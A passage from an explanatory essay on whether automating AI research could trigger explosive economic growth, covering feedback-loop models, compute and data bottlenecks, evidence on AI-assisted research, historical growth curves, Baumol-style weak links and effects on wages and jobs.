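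In Tadepalli's baseline, the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while laboratory staff grows about 2.4-fold. That gives a return on efficiency of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The return on capability is 3.45. This figure is based on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of task length automates about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people.

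Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence. Software progress accelerated in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability, because the ranges are rough and the model leaves a lot out. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations, which is a more solid result. How fast AI becomes cheaper to run matters more here than any other input, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of more than ten.

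### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

Real developers can add to their stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several feedback loops at once. AI helps to design better chips and software. It also raises output, which pays for more chips and research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, when the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

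In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four economists explain that the condition depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each field, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each part of the economy. If AI performs the same share everywhere, the threshold is only 13 per cent.

A simplified sum gives nearly the same answer. Suppose AI performs a fraction $f$ of all tasks, and the effective AI workforce doubles. Effort in every activity then rises by $f$ of a doubling. With a return to research of 5 for chips and about 1 for software, chips improve by $5f$ doublings and software by $f$. Higher production adds another $f$, because it pays for more chips. Better technology in the rest of the economy adds about $0.5f$, which is its return of one third divided by a labour share of 0.6, since part of the extra output goes into ordinary machinery and raises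 output again. All of this enlarges the AI workforce, so the condition for acceleration is

$$(5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)\,f > 1$$

or $f$ above about 13 per cent. Beyond that point, each doubling of the AI workforce leads to more than one further doubling.

The loops raise growth even below the threshold. If each gain produces a further gain half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, so growth doubles and then stays at that rate. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 per cent of tasks, most of the way to the 13 per cent threshold, would double long-run growth.

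Chip research dominates the sum. One of its tasks counts for five times as much as a task in ordinary production, which matches the paper, though the column gives a figure of about ten. If AI does all software research, that alone contributes 1, which is exactly at the threshold. Automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere adds about 0.3. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation of this combined case, output becomes infinite within six years.

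The 13 per cent figure is surprisingly low, largely because of the model's assumptions. The model has no bottlenecks because it assumes that a growing AI workforce can make up for tasks that only people can do. With bottlenecks, each extra AI worker would add less than the one before. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The return of 5 for chips also comes from decades of unusually regular progress, and nobody knows whether research by AI would be as productive over the next few decades. In an economy only slightly above the threshold, growth could take many decades to accelerate noticeably.

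Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The more likely loops are also slower because they require building factories.

### Experiments, trials and data

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the tightest constraint on the software loop. An AI researcher can propose a thousand changes to a training method overnight, but testing them takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of models. If the number of chips is fixed, ten times as many researchers have to share the same computing power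 for their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. In their baseline model it can, because the two are strong substitutes. In their other model, experiments have to grow along with the most advanced AI systems. The elasticity of substitution is then close to zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in a large model. If they do, the loop of AI improving AI can run for longer on existing chips.

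Evidence on past progress tends to support the pessimists. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. The team accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on how much computing power is used. On a fixed stock of chips, most of that gain might never have appeared. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such methods because their employers kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have had a reason to look for others.

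Davidson and colleagues' economic loop is another answer. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, so computing power for experiments need not stay scarce. But the explosion would then no longer come from software alone, and its speed would depend on investors, power supply and construction.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related problem with the usual method, which infers the strength of the loop from historical growth rates. AI researchers could multiply far faster than human researchers ever have, but some research steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million copies cannot do those steps any sooner than one copy can. This lowers $\lambda$ in the formula. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the software loop accelerates only if $\phi$ is above 0.5, rather than above zero.

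Research outside software often depends on physical processes that take time. For example, a drug might take ten years to develop, six of them in trials on patients. If AI eliminated the other four years, the drug would still take six years, and the pace of development would rise by two thirds. More drugs could be developed each year if AI chose better candidates and companies ran many trials side by side. But researchers would still have to wait six years before building on any one result, and a research feedback loop speeds up only if each round takes less time or achieves more.

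AI research could therefore accelerate without economic growth accelerating too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI could advance very quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer within seconds, while improving slowly at messier work. The researchers expect narrow capabilities to accelerate sooner, but say progress could spill over to broad ones, for example if a narrow system discovered how to learn new tasks from much less data.

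Data may be a limit too. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", such as better filtering of training text and expensive new material for later stages of training. Filtering seems to be a one-time gain, but AI could help produce new material by designing practice tasks for later models. Research by Anson Ho and colleagues also suggests that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. If so, data should become less of a constraint as software improves.

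### How much of AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks this estimate is also somewhat high.

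Tests with a fixed goal are more objective. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small AI training program run faster. In May 2025 the best model made it about three times faster, and by April 2026 the best model made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

People still choose the goals, and the evidence that AI is learning to do so is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had erred, the test is better evidence that the models are improving than that their judgement is better than researchers'.

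A fourfold rise in staff productivity speeds up progress less than fourfold, because experiments and computing do not speed up with the staff. The size of the effect is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees strongly and guesses that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough to double the pace.

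METR investigated AI's effect on research from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October. This fits Redwood's view much better than Anthropic's, even allowing for better models by the autumn. METR also found that AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them.

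AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024, before AI was doing much research. That was roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time, so the doubling it found comes on top of the earlier acceleration.

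If a tool made every researcher twice as fast but never improved, the pace of progress would double once and then slow as ideas became harder to find. A self-sustaining loop requires each improvement in AI to add enough research effort to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Raising the score by one point takes software that is about 15 per cent more efficient. If the return to research is 1, that takes about 15 per cent more research effort, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

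Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If productivity quadrupled over the same period, each point raised it by about 9 per cent on average, because $1.09^{16}$ is roughly 4. This is below the threshold, even using a productivity figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. However, they think the effect of each point is growing. They note that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The evidence up to autumn 2026 therefore suggests that the loop is real and getting stronger, but probably cannot yet sustain itself.

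Developers may not run the loop as fast as they could. OpenAI admitted in a blog post that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026).

### An older loop, from ideas to people

Some economists argue that a similar loop accelerated growth for most of human history. In Kremer's model, better technology produces more food, more food supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The formula is the same as for software, with the population in place of the AI researchers. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the number of people.

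Diminishing returns did not necessarily stop this loop. If land earns a third of income and incomes stay at subsistence level, population rises with the cube of technology. Growth then accelerates when $3\lambda + \phi$ is above 1, so if $\lambda$ is 1, $\phi$ only has to be above −2. Kremer found that the population growth rate rose roughly in line with population until well into the twentieth century. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, which together formed the most populous region, had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

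Robin Hanson describes the history of economic growth as a few sudden jumps rather than the smooth curve Kremer sees. In Hanson's account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and they don't show what would cause a third.

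In 2020, David Roodman published a model with random shocks, fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The median date at which output became infinite in the model was 2047. Growth over the past half-century has been slower than a curve of this kind would predict. Ben Garfinkel has pointed out that figures for ancient populations are often little better than guesses, and that a single large change around the Industrial Revolution could explain much of the apparent acceleration.

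Von Foerster's population curve has the same form as Kremer's simplest model and reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. On that curve, population was growing by about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960. Because the growth rate is proportional to population, $\varepsilon$ is 1 in the earlier formula for the date of infinity, which puts that date 1/0.015, or about 67, years after 1960. On 13 November 2026 the world had around 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

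The curve failed because rising output stopped speeding up population growth. Technology and output kept growing, but richer and better-educated families chose to have fewer children. Population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has fallen since, although the world could feed more people than ever. Research effort has since grown mainly because countries have trained a larger share of their people as researchers, and that share cannot keep rising forever.

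AI could restore the link between greater wealth and more researchers. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes a loop, taken from Tom Davidson, in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. A firm with more money can buy more AI researchers immediately, without waiting for a generation to grow up. This is a good reason not to dismiss the ancient record just because growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. However, the values of $\lambda$ and $\phi$ for software or chips cannot be estimated from that record. The new loop could also stop. Von Foerster's loop stopped because people used their new wealth for things other than having more children, and the owners of AI could likewise spend their gains on things other than more research.

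## What could hold growth back even with very capable AI

Even AI that improves itself every few months would not be enough to make housing or hospital care abundant. Most of what people buy takes many kinds of work, and the kinds that stay slow can hold back the rest. Aghion and colleagues built this idea into a model of automation. The same idea is the main reason many economists who expect very capable AI still expect moderate growth.

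The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farms produce far more food per worker than they did a century ago, but food has become so cheap that farming is now a small part of GDP. Spending has moved towards services such as teaching and nursing, where an hour of work achieves about as much as it used to. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As the fast industries' share shrinks, their progress adds less to total growth, which depends more on the slow industries. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may be limited "by what is essential and yet hard to improve".

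### Infinite productivity in half the economy

Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for half of all spending, and the other half stay as they are. Let $X$ be the output of AI's tasks and $M$ the output of the rest, both starting at 1. The earlier formula for machines and workers also works for two groups of tasks:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}M^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

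Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/X + 1/M}$$

When AI becomes infinitely productive, $1/X$ falls to zero and output is $2M$, double its starting level. Better AI can't raise output any further, so it then grows only as fast as the output of the remaining tasks.

| Output of AI's tasks | Total output, $\sigma$ = 0.3 | Total output, $\sigma$ = 0.5 | Total output, $\sigma$ = 1 | AI tasks' share of spending, $\sigma$ = 0.5 |
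|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 1% |
| Infinite | 1.35 | 2 | No limit | 0% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, most of the gain in output comes by the time AI is ten times as productive. AI's tasks are then so cheap that they take only 9 per cent of spending, and going from tenfold to infinite productivity raises total output by only 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, AI's tasks keep half of all spending however cheap they become, so output can rise without limit.

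A bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but the growth rate on the way there also depends on how quickly automation happens. If output doubled over 15 years, that would add about 4.7 per cent a year. If it doubled over three years, growth would be 26 per cent a year and would then stop. In simulations with its GATE model, Epoch AI found that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year when AI had automated only 30 per cent of tasks, though growth above 30 per cent required automating roughly 50 to 70 per cent of them.

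The example also leaves out the people whose work AI has taken over. If half the workforce used to do those tasks, and all of them moved into the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, $M$ would double too. Output would then reach four times its starting level, which means growth of 9.7 per cent a year over 15 years. So even in the bottleneck model, whether growth is fast or very fast may depend on how many displaced office workers can become nurses or electricians.

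The share of tasks that AI takes over matters even more. If workers don't move between tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, infinite productivity in tasks that account for a share $s$ of spending multiplies output by $1/(1-s)$. Output doubles when those tasks are half of spending, but rises 10-fold at nine tenths and 100-fold at 99 per cent, so most of the possible gain comes from the last few tasks.

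### Weak links in the historical record

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links". The related O-ring theory is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The seals turned brittle in the cold in 1986, and their failure caused the shuttle to explode, regardless of how well its other parts worked.

Jones's main historical evidence is that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. This record is a good reason to doubt that one more powerful technology will speed up growth,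 but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could do all the tasks people still do, because no earlier technology came close to that.

The blog Conversable Economist (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, summarises some of the calculations. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy. If it became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2 per cent under the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.5. Jones's figure for the gain in output from replacing all cognitive labour is 19 per cent. The blog describes that labour as half of all inputs, in which case the elasticity must be as low as 0.2 for the formula to give 19 per cent. The formula also gives 19 per cent if cognitive work takes a third of spending and the elasticity is 0.3.

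Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 as their baseline and fit a model of this kind to American data. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

$$Y_i = \psi_{k,i}K_i + \psi_{\ell,i}L_i$$

where the two $\psi$ terms are the productivity of machines and of people at task $i$. Firms automate a task when machines become the cheaper option. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so switching in itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the data.

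Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87 per cent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. If AI follows the same pattern, a better coding model will add little to growth once machines do most coding, and growth will depend on AI moving into new kinds of work. The calculation relies on a history of which tasks firms had automated, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

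One piece of evidence for a low elasticity of substitution is the share of income that goes to owners of computers. This share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing needs other inputs to be useful, its share should fall as it becomes more abundant. But the computers in these figures mostly worked alongside people, so the decline is poor evidence about machines that could replace people.

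In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry did, income becomes infinite around 2060, so even a model with strong bottlenecks can end in a strict singularity. In both cases automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. Growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor (2026). Its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones considers possible, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by then.

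### Five conditions for double-digit growth

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Ben Moll and Imas (2026), makes the most direct case against explosive growth in the near future. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though they do not call it a forecast.

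Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would require growth of 4.7 per cent a year, as in the example above. Becoming ten times as rich would require 16.6 per cent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as now. Growth would also have to build up from today's 2 per cent. If it rose evenly, it would have to reach about 7.5 per cent by the end of the 15 years for people to become twice as rich.

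They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. In their view, though, it happens in practice only if five conditions all hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy a lot of economic value.
- Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

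Companies are finding it hard to turn faster employees into faster businesses. Kelly (2026), in *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, reports that McKinsey found a gap between employees' gains and their companies' gains in August 2026, even though firms had begun to see benefits from AI. According to TechTarget's *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* (2026), the new constraints are data, identity systems, workflows and testing. If an analyst finishes a report in an hour instead of a day but approval still takes a week, the company gains very little.

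Delays in adopting AI matter less when the eventual gain is larger. Suppose AI could double output once, and firms close half of the remaining gap between actual and potential output every 20 years. After 15 years output is about 40 per cent higher, an average gain of only 2.3 per cent a year. The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, assumes the same slow adoption but lets potential output double every year, as it might with AGI. Actual output then grows by about 3 per cent in the first year, 10 in the second, 21 in the third, 36 in the fourth and 55 in the fifth. Slow adoption can prevent double-digit growth if bottlenecks limit the gain, but otherwise delays it by only a few years.

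A weak point in Cunningham's calculation is that in the fifth year, the economy has to add as much output as it produced in total at the start. Economists measured adoption speeds on technologies that never required anything like that, and firms may not be able to install new equipment and reorganise so quickly.

**People may spend little on what AI automates.** This is Baumol's problem again. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of each kind of good, weighted by spending. If output of machine-made goods grows by 30 per cent a year but they take only 10 per cent of spending, they add 3 percentage points to GDP growth. Moll and Imas say the rest of the money could go to messy jobs that AI cannot fully take over, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and "relational" goods. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined relational goods as those whose value depends partly on a human having been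 involved. Therapy might be one example.

Cunningham replies that people have been choosing machine-made goods over human-made ones for 200 years, replacing the local tailor with factory clothes and the local musician with recordings. Cunningham adds that even if people did spend most of their money on human services, the output of everything else could still double every year. The quantity of goods could grow that fast, but measured growth, which is what counts for an economic singularity, would slow as those goods made up a smaller share of spending. A strong preference for human services could therefore hold growth down even if AI could do everything else, which makes this one of the hardest conditions to dismiss.

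**Buyers and investment.** *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's blog, discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that an economy built on mass markets must decline if automation takes away the jobs that pay its customers. But the income workers lose goes to someone else, mostly the owners of the machines, and total spending falls only if the owners neither consume nor invest it. They could invest it in more machines, as in the self-reproducing industrial economy described earlier. However, firms build factories because they expect customers, so if wages fell faster than owners found things worth building, the result could be a deep recession. This could plausibly stall growth for some years, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit.

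**Cyber incidents.** Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. Under the formula, if a task accounts for 2 per cent of spending and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unlimited output of that task raises total output by 2 per cent, whereas cutting it to a tenth lowers total output by 15 per cent. But a single attack lowers output only once, and growth can resume after repairs. If an economy would otherwise grow by 15 per cent a year, attacks could keep growth below 10 per cent only by destroying several per cent of output every year or by frightening firms into using much less AI.

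**Explosive technology growth.** Weak links can also limit research. In slides that Jones presented at the Hoover Institution (2025), the long-run growth of technology with ever more automation, but never complete automation, is

$$g_A = \frac{g_C + g_S}{1-\phi}$$

where $g_S$ is the growth in the number of scientists and $g_C$ is the gain from concentrating them on the tasks that machines cannot do. Take the economy-wide $\phi$ of −2 from before, and let the number of scientists grow by 3 per cent a year. Technology then grows by 1 per cent without further automation. If AI halves the remaining human share of research tasks every 20 years and the elasticity is 0.5, $g_C$ is about 7 per cent and technology grows by 3.3 per cent. That is a big improvement, but it's steady growth, with no explosion. Aghion and colleagues add that growth could even slow if AI made it easier for rivals to take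 business from inventors, since fewer people would then pay for the research that still needs humans.

Moll and Imas go too far in saying that all five conditions must hold. Full automation of production can give double-digit growth without any technical progress, as the earlier growth formula implies, so the fifth condition is unnecessary if the first holds completely. A list of five conditions can also make the outcome look less likely than it is, because the conditions are not independent. Robots good enough for building sites and hospitals, for instance, would speed up automation, leave fewer messy jobs and help with research at the same time. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be only 17 per cent.

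Moll has bet against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, agreed in August 2026. Moll and Andrew Ho staked 240,000 dollars against 60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll's part is 40,000 dollars against MacAskill's 10,000. Imas is not a party to the bet. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession does not count.

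At odds of 4 to 1, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent. The bet is a weak test of the 4 to 5 per cent baseline, because seven years of 12 per cent growth would win it for Moll even though they would show that the essay's argument was badly wrong.

### Land, energy, chips and checking

Some inputs would stay scarce even if AI could do all the work. Suppose natural resources earned 5 per cent of income, as in the earlier example with land, and everything else became unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs were 0.5, output could rise at most 20-fold, or about 22 per cent a year over 15 years. If it were 0.3, the limit would be 3.6-fold, or about 9 per cent a year. Nobody knows which elasticity is closer for land, and the answer could change as people find ways to use less of it.

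Energy sets a more distant limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 6,000 times as much. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year along with output, it would reach that amount in about 33 years. The economy would run into trouble well before then, since people also need land for other things and all that energy ends up as heat. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, about the industrial calculations described earlier, Damon Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Physical limits rule out infinite output, but they do much less to rule out a decade of explosive growth.

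Before growth reaches any such limit, someone has to build the power stations, grid connections and mines. The work is slow while it depends on human crews, so in the near term a shortage of energy is largely due to a shortage of labour.

The number of AI workers may depend on the supply of chips. Cunningham's example starts with 100 million AI workers, one for each high-end AI chip likely to exist in 2030. One chip per worker is a guess. If each worker needed ten, the same workforce would arrive 3.3 years later if the stock of chips doubled yearly, or about two years later if it kept doubling every seven months. A tenfold error would therefore delay the workforce by a few years at most, provided that chip factories can keep expanding at such rates.

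Verification can be a tighter constraint. If AI does a job that used to take a person eight hours, but someone must still spend an hour checking the result, each person can produce at most eight times as much. Jones makes a similar point about science: computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Unlike the limit on land, this constraint could ease if people came to trust AI to do the checking. That may take longest where mistakes are serious and someone has to accept legal responsibility.

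### How much of the dispute is about definitions

Cunningham lists Imas among the people who seem to disagree with the draft's conclusions, but does not discuss Moll and Imas's essay. Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. By this definition, AGI has not arrived if a task that only people can do still holds back output.

With AGI in this sense, standard models predict extremely fast growth. If the effective workforce doubles every year and labour earns two thirds of income, output rises by 59 per cent in a year even without extra machines. (Cunningham's draft puts the rise at a third, which is too low for its own assumptions.) As new machines were added, output would come close to doubling every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

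Cunningham complains that Jones and other economists predict modest growth only because AGI is decades away in their models, and that they do not explain why they are so confident of this. The complaint is partly fair, since Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on the pace of past automation, so AGI by 2030 cannot appear in their results. But the definition of AGI excludes just as much, because it leaves out the years in which AI can do most things and people still have to do the rest. Moll and Imas are writing about that period, and they explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

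The two sides are closer than they sound and disagree mostly about timing. Moll and Imas agree that growth could explode in theory, and in Jones and Tonetti's model it does once machines take over the last tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the divide to how seriously economists take weak links.

Exactly where AI counts as AGI matters less if tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, AI that does 99 per cent of tasks could raise output up to 100-fold. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is about 7-fold, which would still mean growth of 14 per cent a year if spread over 15 years. A system that can do all desk work but no physical work is much further from AGI, and the models predict far smaller gains from it.

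Cunningham cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey with a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts expected this to add only about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth up to 2050, compared with slow AI progress. The scenario doesn't cover all tasks, but 20 more years of progress should close much of that gap. These experts therefore seem to disagree with Cunningham about economics as well as timing.

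Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments. Their forecasts did not converge. The essay suggests that the arguments on both sides are too weak to outweigh what people already believe about how the world changes.

### AI's abilities and measured output in 2026

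AI can now solve famous problems in mathematics, but so far it has barely affected economic output. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America put the measured effect at 0.1 per cent in May, while the world economy was growing by 3.5 per cent. In November the economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, saw signs of higher productivity from AI but called them "debatable and not large".

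Weak links would produce this gap between AI's abilities and GDP growth. Mathematical research is a tiny part of the economy and software is only about 2 per cent, so even perfect AI in both would barely raise GDP. Slow adoption would also produce the gap, and so could the way GDP is measured. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital spending, while understating its wider effects on productivity.

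AI's small effect so far is strong evidence against predictions of double-digit growth within a year or two, such as Elon Musk's, mentioned in the essay on Imas's blog, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s. In the bottleneck model, output responds less and less if AI keeps getting better only at tasks it can already do. For output to rise a lot, AI would have to take over work that now accounts for a lot of spending, such as construction and care, and its success in mathematics is weak evidence about how soon that will happen.

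## What the models predict for jobs, wages and labour's share of income

Even if AI raises output a great deal, workers could end up richer or poorer, and a forecast of the labour share alone cannot show which. Rearranging the definition of the labour share gives the average wage:

$$w = s_L \times \frac{Y}{L}$$

Here $L$ counts only employed people. Suppose output doubles, labour's share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, and one job in ten disappears. The average wage rises by 48 per cent, and workers as a group earn a third more. If output rises by only 20 per cent, with the same fall in labour's share and the same job losses, the average wage falls by 11 per cent.

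### Whether the new jobs would go to people

Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by pointing out that the amount of work is not fixed. When machines make one thing cheaply, people have money left over for other things, and supplying those creates new jobs. Chace (2025) accepts that this has been true in the past, but argues that the new jobs need not go to people. America had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about 2 million horses now. Economic growth since then has created plenty of new transport work, but engines have done it.

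Chace expects that as long as there are some jobs only people can do, demand for that work will keep almost everyone employed, although they will have to change jobs more and more often. Once machines can do those jobs too, the economy could go from full employment to full unemployment very quickly. Chace thinks 2040 is a reasonable possibility for this.

One reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be more profitable to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. Suppose an hour of computing power can produce either 100 dollars' worth of drug research or 20 dollars' worth of bookkeeping. Even if AI keeps books better than any person, the owner of the computing power will use it for research and leave the bookkeeping to people. People keep that work only while computing power is scarce enough to have better uses. As it becomes more plentiful, the most valuable research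 gets done, and eventually another hour of computing earns only 20 dollars in research. Owners then use some of it for bookkeeping, where a person who works half as fast can earn at most 10 dollars an hour.

Comparative advantage therefore gives people something to do, but it does not guarantee a wage they can live on. Horses probably still had a comparative advantage in something in 1930, but their work was often worth less than their feed. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that whether very low wages would lead to unemployment depends partly on how people respond, since some would work for any wage. Chace's sudden jump to full unemployment therefore needs a further assumption, such as that most people refuse the wages on offer or that minimum-wage laws prohibit them.

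The other reply is that customers will pay to be served by a human. If people always spent a fifth of their income on services that only humans could provide, and nearly all of that money went to workers, labour's share could not fall much below 20 per cent. Wages would then grow as fast as the economy. Once output per worker had tripled, that fifth would be worth as much as the 60 per cent that workers receive today.

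For this to happen, buyers must still care who did the work even when a machine does it better, and their spending on human services must keep pace with their income. Yale economist Restrepo (2025) doubts the first condition in *We Won't be Missed*. An AI therapist could know its patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour, and few parents would refuse a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. The argument is strong for medicine, where patients mainly want the result, but weaker for live music or sport, where watching a person perform is much of the appeal. For example, audiences still follow human chess champions even though computers have played better for decades.

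### Restrepo's model, step by step

Restrepo's model gives a more precise account of what comparative advantage can and cannot do after AGI. It starts with two ways of getting work done:

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{c}$$

$X$ is the amount of some kind of work, $L$ is the hours people spend on it, and $Q$ is the computing power that AI uses for it. For physical jobs, $Q$ also includes the energy and other resources that machines need. $c$ is the amount of computing power it takes to replace one human hour. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work for some finite $c$, however large, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

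Restrepo then divides work into two types. Work is a bottleneck if, without more of it, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. (This differs slightly from the earlier use of "bottleneck", because here AI may be able to do the work.) Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price soaring. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and academic economics as examples.

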